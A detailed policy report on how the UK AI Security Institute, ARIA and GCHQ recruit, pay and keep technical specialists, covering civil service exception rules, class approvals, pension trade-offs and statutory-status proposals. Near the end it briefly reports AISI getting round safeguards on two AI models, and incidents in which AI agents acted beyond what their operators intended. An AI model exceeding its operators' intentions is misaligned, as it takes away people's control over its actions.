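Even if AISI offers a good salary, it can lose candidates to other employers by hiring too slowly. The people it wants usually go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission. Ordinary civil service recruitment usually takes much longer, partly because the law requires an open competition for most jobs. AISI has therefore hired many of its best-paid specialists under legal exceptions to this requirement, on two-year contracts. This lets it choose people faster, but outsiders are less able to check its choices, and the recruits have to compete again if they want to stay permanently.

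### The ordinary rule

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, *Selections for appointments to the civil service*, requires departments to appoint on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) define these terms. Appointing on merit means giving the job to the person who would do it best, judged against published criteria. A fair process is impartial and treats candidates consistently, and an open one starts with a public advert that anyone may answer.

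These rules let departments recruit faster than usual. Departments can run an advert for any period long enough to attract a strong and diverse field, and they do not have to hold interviews. The panel can have as few as two people. If there are more good candidates than jobs, then for up to 12 months the department can appoint the others to similar posts without testing them again.

The main legal obstacle is that a panel filling one job must rank all the suitable candidates and offer the job to the best, so it cannot hire an excellent engineer who applies on the first day while others are still waiting for their tests. A department can recruit continuously for several jobs, but by the end it must not have hired anyone who did worse than someone it rejected. That is difficult to guarantee if it makes an offer in March and keeps taking applications until June.

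The rules also require a department to get the Commission's approval before offering more than 20% above the advertised salary. For a job advertised at £145,000, the most it can offer without approval is £174,000, which happens to be the Treasury's threshold too.

### What the law allows instead

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Commission exempt appointments from competition only if this meets the needs of the civil service or allows it to join a government employment initiative for major employers, such as a scheme for people with criminal convictions. Departments that want engineers rely on the first ground.

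The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception. Four are useful for hiring specialists.

| Exception | When a department can use it | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment | The need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition | Two years |
| Secondment | An outside employer lends the person | Two years |
| Highly specialist skills | The civil service lacks the skills, and a competition is unlikely to find someone in time | Two years |
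| Former civil servant | The person originally won a job in open competition and left within the last five years | None, but the new job cannot be at a higher grade |

Departments rarely use the exception for highly specialist skills, although it seems well suited to AI researchers. The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 461 requests in 2024–25, including 227 for secondments, 180 for temporary appointments and only five for highly specialist skills. A temporary appointment is probably easier to justify because the department has to show only that the job is urgent or short, not that nobody in government could do it.

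Secondments suit people whose employers want them back. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) describes a department that needed a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted software safely. The department could not match industry salaries, so it brought in an engineer on secondment. A secondment counts as an appointment by exception even if the person won the post in open competition. The Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists the health department's director general for finance, who won the post in this way, with a term of 36 months.

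Exceptions accounted for about 7% of civil service appointments in 2024–25, or 4,498 out of 60,544.

### When the Commission must approve

Departments can make most of these appointments on their own authority. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms* list four cases in which they need its approval first:

- The job is at director level (SCS pay band 2) or above, or pays at least the minimum salary for a director.
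- The department wants to extend or change an appointment of that kind.
- The same person had another appointment by exception in the previous 12 months.
- The appointment, or a series of them, will last more than two years.

The salary test brings AISI's engineers under the Commission's control. The minimum for a director was £98,000 in 2024, according to the *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024), and has been £105,000 since April 2026, which is also where AISI's Level 5 begins. The Commission must be counting the technical allowance as salary, because its lists of director-level appointments include software engineers. If the government raises the minimum again and AISI's pay scale stays frozen, DSIT will be able to appoint people at the bottom of Level 5 without the Commission's approval.

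The Commission looks at a secondee's whole salary, whoever pays it. A secondment that costs too little to need the Treasury's approval may therefore still need the Commission's.

The Commission rarely refuses a request outright. In 2024–25 it considered 126 requests for new appointments at this level, approved 114 as submitted and partly approved the other 12. Departments may have dropped their weakest cases before applying, so these figures do not show that the Commission is lenient. The bigger problem for AISI was having to make a separate case for each candidate while that candidate considered other offers.

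### How the class approval works

In 2024 AISI and the Commission began testing a way round this. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to a set number of appointments of one kind before the department knows whom it will hire. A bulk approval instead covers a group of people the department has already named.

DSIT first argued in a business case that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that the jobs required specialised AI and technical skills that DSIT could not find elsewhere in government.

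The Civil Service Commission then agreed to a small number of appointments, with conditions on the type of role and how AISI had to assess candidates, including several technical and behavioural interviews. If it met these conditions, AISI could choose someone and make an offer without sending the case to the Commission.

AISI had to report its appointments regularly, and the Commission checked them against the conditions. As AISI's procedures and reporting improved, the Commission expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more appointments by exception. It has not said how many it allowed at first, how many it allows now, or how long AISI takes to hire someone under the scheme.

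The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One allowed the Ministry of Defence to take Australians on secondment for up to five years so they could learn to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another allowed the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, to borrow digital specialists on directors' salaries for jobs as junior as Grade 7.

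A department that wants a class approval would be wise to design its tests before it applies and to ask for only a few posts. AISI won more freedom by showing that it had used the first appointments properly.

### Counting AISI's appointments

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 lists 33 appointments. Fifteen were 24-month temporary appointments at AISI. The other 18 were secondments, including 12 lawyers at the competition regulator, most of whom stayed for about five months.

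Six of the AISI entries are dated 24 October, after the period ended, and excluding them leaves nine. Adding up several lists could count those six twice.

Eight of the 15 were researchers, research engineers or people leading research and testing. Four were software engineers or their managers. The others were a chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and someone in charge of technical engagement. The case for appointing AI researchers this way is strong. It is harder to argue that government lacked software engineering skills, because many departments employ software engineers. AISI could reply that it needed the engineers urgently, which is enough to justify a temporary appointment.

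The list understates how much AISI relies on exceptions, because it leaves out people whose names are confidential and anyone paid less than a director. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists 15 appointments by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Five were technical staff at AISI, four of them SEOs. The SEOs were probably on AISI's Level 4, which pays no more than £95,000, so DSIT could appoint them without the Commission's approval. DSIT called its recent number of exceptions typical in its *Response* (2024) to an earlier request.

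*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the AI Safety Institute's advert for its head of recruitment and operations, put the workforce at around 250. The 15 people on the Commission's list would be about 6% of that.

An appointment by exception can still begin with a public advert. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute advertised a job for an interface engineer. Outside applicants could join on a contract marked "Temporary (not fair and open)" or on secondment. Existing civil servants could join only on loan from their own department, which had to agree before they applied. All applicants had to be available for at least four days a week and for at least 12 months.

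### Tests, nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute tests its technical candidates more thoroughly than the exception rules require. Besides the interviews, these candidates may have to write code at home or solve problems in a technical interview. Non-technical candidates have two to four interviews and sometimes a presentation or a written task. The institute tells them they need not answer in the rigid format common in civil service interviews, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, their action and the result. This small change removes an advantage that existing civil servants have over outsiders.

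The tests make a bad appointment less likely but take time. A candidate with two tests and four interviews is unlikely to finish within a week. Under the class approval, AISI does not have to wait for the regulator or for other candidates, but it still has to arrange the interviews and complete any security checks.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for its technical jobs. Its non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or indefinite leave to remain in Britain.

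Security vetting may exclude some foreign specialists whom AISI could otherwise hire. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from California on a 24-month contract would meet the two-year requirement only when the contract ended. AISI can still employ such people on work that needs no clearance, so managers should decide how much vetting a job needs before advertising it.

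### Patronage and weaker scrutiny

Open competition exists partly to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends. Several appointments by exception attracted public attention soon after the 2024 general election, and the Commission reviewed the appointments by exception that departments had made without its approval in July and August. It counted 550, about half the number it would have expected from the previous year's figures. It found only two breaches of the rules, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office.

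This is fairly reassuring about the system as a whole, but the review relied on what departments reported and did not reconsider any individual decision. Some departments had not explained why they chose a particular person. Others cited budget or staffing limits, which the Commission said were unlikely to justify an exception. The Commission also said that having worked for or donated to a political party does not disqualify anyone from becoming a civil servant. Departments are responsible for the background checks.

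The Civil Service Commission recommended fuller application forms, approval by senior staff and better records. By March 2026, 52% of organisations had adopted all its recommendations and the rest had adopted some, according to the Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026).

At AISI, the coding tests and technical interviews are probably the best protection against patronage, because a well-connected candidate who cannot program would struggle to pass them. They offer less protection for jobs such as engagement lead, where the panel relies more on its own judgement.

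A class approval also weakens scrutiny because the Commission checks the process in advance but sees each person's details only after AISI has chosen them. To compensate, it requires regular reports and publishes the names of the higher-paid recruits every six months. The lists omit salaries and the number of other candidates, so readers cannot tell whether someone better applied. Rejected candidates seem unable to complain to the Commission about appointments by exception, because it accepts complaints only about open competitions and some senior internal ones.

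The Commission also audits departments, and in 2024–25 it rated DSIT "fair", the second of four possible ratings. Across the civil service, one common serious breach was paying people above the salary threshold without the Commission's approval. The Commission can withdraw a department's freedom to make exceptions, which gives AISI a strong reason to keep good records.

### Conflicts of interest

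AISI tests models made by companies that its staff may come from or hope to join. A secondee from one of these companies has the clearest conflict of interest, because the company still employs them and will probably decide their next promotion. Someone on a two-year contract may also hesitate to criticise a company that could hire them afterwards.

The Commission mostly leaves departments to manage conflicts of interest. It expects them to consider these before approving an exception, and in its review it praised departments that made recruits declare any conflict to their director and agree how to manage it. All appointees must also follow the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality. The obvious precaution with a secondee from an AI company is to keep them away from tests of that company's models and from its competitors' secrets, but that would also make them less useful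 to AISI.

People who leave must follow the business appointment rules, under which the government can set conditions on a former official's next job. In October 2025 the Commission took over the most senior cases from a committee that the government had closed. It had considered 20 by the end of November, according to *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025). Departments handle less senior cases. DSIT publishes its decisions for deputy directors, directors and people at equivalent levels, but it is unclear whether that includes a highly paid engineer who manages nobody.

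The conditions vary a good deal. In 2025 DSIT approved moves to Anthropic by two officials, neither of whom it described as AISI staff. One was a deputy director for international AI policy. DSIT removed her from all current policy discussions and barred her from dealing with the government for three months. She also could not lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, although she could share its research and work on its agreement with the government. The other, a head of AI engineering, joined the company the day after leaving. He had to stay out of relevant commercial discussions until he left, not use privileged information and, for two years, check the rules before taking other jobs.

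The ban on using privileged information matters most for AISI, whose researchers see several companies' unreleased models. It is also the hardest condition to enforce, because a researcher who returns every document can still remember which methods worked on a competitor's model.

### When the two years end

A temporary appointment ends just when a researcher has learned how government works. To get a permanent job, the researcher has to win an open competition, because the Commission lets departments make temporary staff permanent without one only if they are administrative assistants or administrative officers, the most junior grades.

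The Commission can agree to extend the contract. In 2024–25 it considered 49 requests to extend appointments at director level or on equivalent pay, approved 41 in full and six in part, and refused two. A request is therefore likely to succeed, but a researcher with a firm offer from industry may not want to wait for the decision.

The Commission worries more about contracts that are too long. It criticised departments that used the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner, and told them to plan for each person's replacement from the start. This approach is a good answer to the complaint that exceptions are unfair, but it does not help AISI keep experienced people. Shorter contracts would make it even harder to persuade someone to leave a permanent job.

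The earliest contracts on the 2025 list should end in about April 2027. The business department reviews its exceptions three months before they expire, which the Commission considers good practice. That is probably too late for AI researchers, since anyone worried about their contract will already be talking to other employers. AISI would do better to advertise a permanent version of the job at least six months before the contract ends, and to tell the researcher at the start that it plans to.

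## Moving the work to an arm's-length body: ARIA

AISI must follow the Civil Service Commission's rules because its direct employees are civil servants. An arm's-length body can employ specialists on other terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research with a high risk of failure, pays its chief executive more than £380,000 a year. But ARIA's freedom over pay comes mainly from a special agreement with the Treasury, and other public research bodies have not been given a similar one. AISI might gain something by leaving its department, though the people who want to change its legal status mainly want to give it power over AI companies.

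### Which pay controls apply to ARIA

Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA is not a "servant or agent of the Crown". Its employees are therefore not civil servants, and the law on competition for civil service jobs does not cover them. ARIA says it still appoints people on merit after fair and open competition, but it does not need the Commission's permission to appoint them another way. For example, it can offer an outsider a three-year contract, while AISI's usual limit is two years.

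ARIA has less freedom over pay than over recruitment. The table draws on the Act and on DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and its parent department work together.

| Control | Does it bind ARIA? |
|---|---|
| Civil Service Commission's recruitment rules | No |
| Senior civil service pay bands | No, but the agreement encourages ARIA to keep senior staff's pay awards in line with those of its other staff |
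| Annual pay remit | Partly: ARIA "will aim to follow" it |
| Treasury approval of high salaries | Yes, except for 24 senior posts |
| Minister's consent to staff pay | Yes |
| Department's approval of redundancy payments and pension changes | Yes |

The exemption for 24 posts is the most valuable of these freedoms. In September 2022 the Chancellor agreed that ARIA could exceed the Treasury's senior pay thresholds in these posts for ten years without seeking approval each time. Four are executive posts, including the chief executive's, and the other 20 are for programme managers, scientific staff or heads of units. ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026, so the exemption could cover more than a quarter of them. For any other post paying more than £174,000, ARIA needs the Chief Secretary's approval, as a department does.

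Needing the minister's consent seems to be less of a burden than it sounds, because the department approved ARIA's pay policy at the start and ARIA sets salaries within it. ARIA also had to clear only one business case with the Treasury for its entire first funding settlement.

The agreement was due for review by January 2026, but its web page, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), lists no update after April 2023. ARIA now names the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as its sponsor. The exemption probably still applies, because HM Treasury expects arrangements it has already agreed to continue under its newer rules.

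### Who approves the chief executive's salary

The Act let the Secretary of State decide the pay of ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur. ARIA's chair sets the pay of later chief executives after consulting the other non-executive members, and the Secretary of State must consent. This second rule first applied to Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026.

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* instead says that the Secretary of State sets the chief executive's pay, without distinguishing the first chief executive from later ones. The Act is the better authority, and ARIA may have kept the wording from Gur's time. Either way, a minister has to agree to the salary, but the Chief Secretary does not, because the post is one of the 24.

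The Secretary of State has more control over the chief executive's salary than over who is appointed. Once the chair has chosen a chief executive, the Secretary of State can refuse consent to the appointment only on national security grounds, but the Act does not limit the grounds for refusing consent to the pay.

### What ARIA pays

The table gives full-year equivalents for 2025–26, since several executives changed jobs or served for only part of the year.

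| Post | Salary and allowances | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | £380,000–£385,000 | £40,000–£45,000 |
| Deputy chief executive | £295,000–£300,000 | £30,000–£35,000 |
| Chief AI scientist | £255,000–£260,000 | £25,000–£30,000 |
| Chief finance and operating officer (until March 2026) | £180,000–£185,000 | £20,000–£25,000 |
| Interim chief financial officer | £145,000–£150,000 | £15,000–£20,000 |
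| Chief of staff | £145,000–£150,000 | £15,000–£20,000 |

Gur and Fisher were on the same pay, more than twice the prime minister's salary. The deputy chief executive received £205,000 to £210,000 in salary during the year, so the figure in the table probably reflects a promotion in March. The chief AI scientist is the most useful comparison for AISI, because the job is technical and pays at least £110,000 more than AISI's Level 7.

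Pay at ARIA falls quickly below executive level. A 2025 advert for its Director of Operations offered £127,050. The median employee earned £92,925 in 2025–26, and the highest-paid director earned 4.6 times as much, including performance pay. Three-quarters of staff earned £140,000 or less. ARIA has therefore used its freedom mainly to pay a small number of people very well, while AISI can offer £145,000 to a researcher who manages nobody.

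The pay remit still seems to matter in practice. ARIA's median pay rose from £90,000 the previous year by exactly 3.25%, the main limit on civil service pay awards for 2025–26. This could be a coincidence, but ARIA more likely gave ordinary staff the same rise as a typical department did. Average salaries rose much faster, by 9.7%, which ARIA attributes mainly to having more senior research staff.

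ARIA's pension is also much worse than the civil service one. The agency pays 5% of salary into a personal pension pot, while departments contribute 28.97%. Salary and pension together cost ARIA about £97,600 for its median employee. A department would spend the same on a civil servant earning about £75,700, which is roughly where Grade 6 starts in London. Much of the extra salary that ARIA pays its ordinary staff therefore makes up for its smaller pension contribution.

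Outsiders can see what ARIA's executives earn, but ARIA does not publish what its programme directors earn or how many of the 24 exempt posts it has filled. The agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, although the department can release information it holds about ARIA.

### Headcount and turnover

ARIA grew from 53 staff to 86 in the year to March 2026, and the number on fixed-term contracts more than doubled. It had 81.5 full-time equivalent staff: 38.5 permanent employees, 29.8 on fixed-term contracts, 3.3 secondees and 9.9 temporary staff or contractors.

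ARIA's turnover was 17.3%, up from 7.5% the year before. That is slightly above the range for government digital staff, but ARIA's figure includes people whose fixed terms or secondments ended, and because the organisation is so small, it represents only about a dozen departures. The chief executive and the finance chief both left their posts that year. ARIA added changes in key personnel to its list of main operational risks and documented how its critical teams work, so that it would keep that knowledge when people left.

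### Why programme directors leave after three years

ARIA's programme directors are scientists and engineers who each design a research programme, usually worth about £50 million, and choose which universities and companies to fund. They normally serve for three years, which can be extended by two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency copied these term limits from DARPA, the American defence research agency where Fisher used to work.

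The main argument for fixed terms is that people with little time make decisions sooner. A director with three years to show progress is more likely to stop a failing project and move the money to a better one. Regular departures also let ARIA bring in people from new fields, and departing directors can return to their own fields with more experience.

ARIA's programme on safeguards for AI shows how a handover can work. David Dalrymple led it for almost three years before Nora Ammann, its science and technology lead from the start, took over. The programme is now turning towards cyber security, partly because AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected.

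ARIA's advert for its next group of directors closed in September 2026. In it, ARIA promised every new director the same total pay, so that people from different careers could work as equals, but did not give the figure. Paying them all the same avoids arguments over who deserves a higher salary, but it also means ARIA cannot offer more to someone who would give up an unusually well-paid job.

Recruitment takes months even without the civil service rules. ARIA plans for these directors to start in May 2027, at least seven months after the closing date, and they must also pass national security vetting. A researcher with an offer from an AI company would probably not wait that long. However, ARIA recruits directors in groups and has less need to hurry than AISI.

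Fixed terms also suit a funding agency better than a testing laboratory. ARIA's directors mostly manage other people's research, which can continue when a director leaves. AISI's own researchers do much of its work, so if the person who designed a difficult test leaves after two years, AISI may lose the ability to run it properly.

### Other research bodies pay less

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is an arm's-length body like ARIA, but it is still subject to the ordinary pay controls. Its *Pay and reward policy* states that civil service pay guidance applies to it every year, along with any limits the Secretary of State sets. Some groups of its staff have special arrangements.

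The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is a charity, so it is even further from Whitehall. It still pays less than AISI for similar work. Its October 2026 advert, *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, offers £96,000 to £115,000 for someone with an international reputation to lead research on using AI to model and control physical systems. They will set the direction of the research, manage a team of researchers and engineers, help to raise money, and continue to do technical work.

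The closest job at AISI is probably head of a research team at Level 6, which pays between £125,000 and £135,000. AISI therefore pays at least £10,000 more than the Turing's maximum, despite being part of a department. The Turing job is permanent, however, and some scientists would prefer that to a higher salary on a two-year contract.

An organisation that wants to pay high salaries needs money as well as permission. Scientists at the Alan Turing Institute have to help find funding for their own research, which presumably limits what the institute can promise them.

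### What AISI would gain by leaving

The clearest benefit would be in recruitment. A separate AISI could give a researcher a permanent contract after whatever tests it chose, without a class approval or a second competition two years later. It could probably also set its own pay scale, once the department had approved a policy, instead of adding a large allowance to a civil service salary.

AISI could also exchange pension for salary, as ARIA does. A Level 7 researcher costs AISI £166,613 in salary and pension contributions. With a 5% pension contribution, AISI could raise that person's salary by about £13,700 a year, to about £158,700, at the same total cost, ignoring national insurance. Like the technical allowance, this would mainly suit people who plan to return to industry.

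The gain at the top of the scale is less certain. AISI would need an exemption like ARIA's to pay many people above £174,000, and HM Treasury will not grant one merely because a body wants to pay more. Exemptions also usually carry the condition that nobody in an exempt post may earn more than the chief executive. AISI advertised its director's job at no more than £162,500, so it would have to pay its head much more before it could use the exemption for researchers. ARIA does not have this problem because its chief executive earns over £380,000.

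AISI may be able to get such an exemption without leaving its department, since DSIT or its successor could ask the Treasury for one on its behalf. This would be much quicker than creating a new organisation. The government announced ARIA's funding in 2020, but the agency did not legally exist until January 2023.

### What AISI might lose

AISI is unusually close to ministers. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office gave AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, the additional role of security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, and Downing Street published their letter the next day. The head of an arm's-length body can also write to the Prime Minister, but would probably take part in fewer of the daily conversations in which ministers decide what to do.

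Ministers would also have less control over AISI. The agreement with ARIA promises it "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research, and ministers can give it directions only for national security reasons. That freedom suits a body that funds speculative science, but the government is unlikely to give AISI the same freedom because it may want a dangerous new model tested at short notice. Without that freedom, the case for treating AISI's pay like ARIA's would be weaker.

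Access to secret intelligence is more difficult. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said AISI works with the national security community and other government experts. AISI could still do this if it left the department, since ARIA vets its programme directors and the Turing expects its distinguished scientist to work in classified settings where necessary. But a new organisation would have to arrange secure systems and agree how to share information, and intelligence officials might be more cautious with it at first.

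AISI has little legal authority to lose by moving to an arm's-length body. It depends on AI companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot stop them from releasing a model. Parliament could pass a law giving AISI that power, or could instead give it to a minister and keep AISI in the department as the technical adviser. Becoming a regulator might make AISI's present work harder, because companies may share less with an organisation that can use the information against them.

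### Who wants a statutory AISI

The most detailed proposal comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. It wants AISI to become an independent regulator under DSIT, with the power to enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. It also argues that the government, in its response to a 2025 plan for developing AI in Britain, has already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. ControlAI argues for the change because companies' safety commitments are voluntary, and does not present it as a way to raise salaries.

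A public petition made a similar request in May 2025, asking for "legal authority and resources" to evaluate models before their release (Parallel Parliament, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, 2025). Resources could include money for salaries, but the petition did not mention pay. It had 15 signatures when Parallel Parliament estimated that it would finish with 84.

Parliament has shown more interest. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 an MP told the Commons that voluntary commitments through AISI were not enough. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the following month a member of the House of Lords said AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, but that Anthropic had released its model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed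 that AISI had tested both models beforehand.

### What ministers have said

Ministers have moved from a general promise of legislation to a rather vague review. In March 2025 Clark, then a DSIT minister, repeated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July another MP asked her directly about statutory powers for AISI. She replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and did not commit to giving AISI any powers (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the Lords much the same answer about regulators in October (Lloyd 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

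The government's tone changed in 2026, after several AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business and science committee that the government was examining how "existing institutions" needed to respond and was considering all options. Those options could include changing AISI's status, though Narayan did not mention this in the letter.

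In October, Narayan (2026) went a little further in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also called AISI a "brilliant part of the British state", which does not suggest that he planned to move it out of government. Later that month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article in The House magazine, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

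Neither these ministers nor the campaigners gave pay as a reason for changing AISI's status. If the government does introduce a bill to give AISI new powers, it would be sensible to settle AISI's pay arrangements at the same time. The Chancellor agreed ARIA's exemption four months before the agency legally existed, so ARIA could offer high salaries from its first day.

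## Keeping cyber specialists at GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications for British intelligence, has a longer published record of trying to keep technical specialists than any other part of government. It includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises government and business on cyber-attacks and helps respond to them. GCHQ has tried retention bonuses and payments for skill, but it still offers engineers less than GDS does. Slow vetting now seems to limit its growth at least as much as low pay.

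### The warnings of 2011 and 2012

In February 2011 GCHQ's director, Iain Lobban, gave evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies. He said he needed "internet whizzes" for cyber work but was losing some every month to companies like Microsoft and Google. They were leaving for "three times the salary and the car". He said he could offer them a fantastic mission but could not compete on pay.

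In 2009–10 GCHQ had 297 contractors at an average cost of £145,138 a year, compared with £44,534 for a full-time employee. GCHQ said it used contractors because public sector pay was limited and some projects were short. The committee urged it to do what it could within the pay limits, and asked the Cabinet Office to consider bonuses for specialist skills like those in the United States.

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Annual Report 2010–2011* (2011) was rather complacent. Ministers said GCHQ already made retention payments, which helped to keep the number of leavers low, and they left any further action on specialist pay to individual departments.

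Lobban and the ministers could both have been right. GCHQ took on 491 people in 2009–10 and grew by 282, so about 209 must have left, or 4% of its staff. That rate is very low, but a few dozen internet specialists could have left without raising it much.

GCHQ adopted a bonus system for specialist skills in January 2012, according to Computerworld's *GCHQ '3 times more likely' to lose cyber security skills*. The committee's next report found that the problem had got worse, and that GCHQ was three times more likely than private employers to lose these specialists. The bonuses had been running for only a few months, so it was too early to judge their effect. GCHQ also had more specialists to lose, having increased its staff working on network defence and cyber-attacks by almost a third in two years, according to Silicon UK's *GCHQ Needs More Cyber War Skills, Say MPs*.

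The committee now called the losses "a matter of grave concern" and wanted GCHQ, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury to agree a package by April 2013. Ministers accepted this in the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012). They admitted that GCHQ had "continued and increasing difficulty" in recruiting and keeping specialists, and promised measures well before the deadline.

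It is unclear what GCHQ got. The *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Annual Report 2012-2013* (2013) answers 17 of the committee's conclusions, none of which is about keeping specialists. The package may have worked, or the committee may have had more urgent concerns that year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Poaches Cyber Talent From Britain’s Spy Agency* describes a later annual report in which GCHQ was again losing specialists to technology companies.

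### Missed recruitment targets

In December 2023, The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reported that the agency's workforce had fallen to its lowest level in three years. It listed slow hiring, the pay gap and the pandemic among the causes. GCHQ has grown since then, but more slowly than it wanted. The figures in the table come from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

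| Year to 31 March | New recruits | Original target | Reduced target | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 386 | 739 | – | 7,082 |
| 2023 | 586 | 820 | 601 | 7,162 |
| 2024 | 774 | 1,131 | 911 | 7,549 |

GCHQ cut its recruitment targets during 2022–23 and 2023–24 because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet so many people. It finished 234 short of its original target in the first year and 357 short in the second, and the cuts account for 219 and 220 of those shortfalls. Higher pay would not have filled the places it cut any sooner, because GCHQ could not have processed the extra recruits.

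Vetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. MI5, the domestic security service, vets its recruits to the same highest level, yet it beat its recruitment target in 2022–23 and reached 91% of its target in 2023–24. GCHQ probably needs more people with scarce technical skills than MI5 does. Engineering, IT services and the exploitation of technical capabilities made up about half of GCHQ's work in March 2024.

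The same method gives about 500 leavers in 2022–23 (7% of staff) and about 390 in 2023–24 (5%). These are rough estimates, because the staff totals count part-timers as fractions and the recruitment figures may not. They suggest that turnover at GCHQ is higher than in 2009–10 but still lower than among digital staff in the rest of government, where it is between 6% and 15%. GCHQ's rate covers linguists and administrators as well as engineers, so turnover among its technical staff may be higher.

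### What GCHQ pays now

GCHQ now advertises skills payments. The table uses four of its job adverts. Two of them, *Software engineers* and *Senior Software Engineers*, are GCHQ's own postings from 2026. The other two are copies published by IT Jobs Watch (*Associate Software Engineer*, from about October 2025) and Focus on Force (*Lead Software Engineers*, undated).

| Job | Advertised salary | Possible later increase for skills | Joining bonus |
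|---|---|---|---|
| Associate software engineer | £36,408 | Not stated | £2,000 |
| Software engineer | £42,630–£46,246 | Not stated | £2,000 |
| Senior software engineer | £50,354–£60,036 | £9,766 | £3,500 |
| Lead software engineer | £56,944–£62,477 | Up to £18,720 | Not stated |

A software engineer at GCHQ gets a base salary of £35,134 to £38,750, a fixed "concessionary payment" of £2,758 and a skills payment of up to £4,738. GCHQ sets the skills payment by an assessment at interview and pays it from the first day. The advertised range includes the full skills payment at both ends, so someone who did badly in the assessment could start on as little as £37,892, nearly £5,000 below the advertised minimum.

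Senior engineers can ask for a higher skills rating after they join. A successful assessment would raise an engineer's pay from £60,036 to £69,802. GCHQ pays half the joining bonus on arrival and half after probation, so the bonus gives people no incentive to stay beyond the first few months.

GCHQ's software engineering salaries are ordinary for government. HMRC, the tax authority, offered £42,631 to £46,077 for a *Junior Software Engineer (Technical Exploitation)*, a London job in fraud investigation. That is almost exactly GCHQ's range for a software engineer. HMRC offered £50,686 to £55,157 for a *Senior Software Engineer (Technical Exploitation)*. GCHQ's jobs are in Cheltenham and Manchester, where living costs should be lower, and its senior engineers have more room to progress.

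GDS pays senior developers much more than GCHQ pays senior engineers. A senior developer at GDS earns at least £59,510 outside London, £526 less than the most GCHQ offers a new senior engineer, and can earn up to £80,541. A GCHQ lead engineer with the largest skills payment would earn £81,197, which is £656 more than that maximum. AISI's most junior technical staff start on £65,000.

### How free GCHQ is to set pay

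GCHQ has more freedom than a government department in choosing whom to appoint. The 2010 Act that requires open competition for civil service jobs excludes the three intelligence agencies, so GCHQ does not need the Civil Service Commission's permission to hire someone directly. It says it still recruits fairly and on merit.

GCHQ's freedom over pay is harder to establish. It has its own pay scales and allowances, and in 2011 it was itself reviewing its retention payments. It also appears to run skills payments separately from the digital and data pay framework, something a department could not start doing today.

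GCHQ could not match private salaries on its own authority in 2012, even though its director and a parliamentary committee were both asking for action. It had to negotiate with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, as a department would. GCHQ, MI5 and SIS, the foreign intelligence service, share one budget, the Single Intelligence Account, which came to £4.9 billion in 2023–24. A large pay rise for GCHQ's engineers could leave less for the other two agencies. It is unclear whether GCHQ's skills payments count towards the annual cap on pay rises.

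### Why people stay and why they leave

The work itself is GCHQ's best means of keeping specialists. For example, GCHQ is expanding its capacity to break into computer networks abroad, which would be a crime for a private company. An engineer who enjoys such work has few other places to do it legally. Lobban relied on this attraction in 2011, but people still left for three times the salary.

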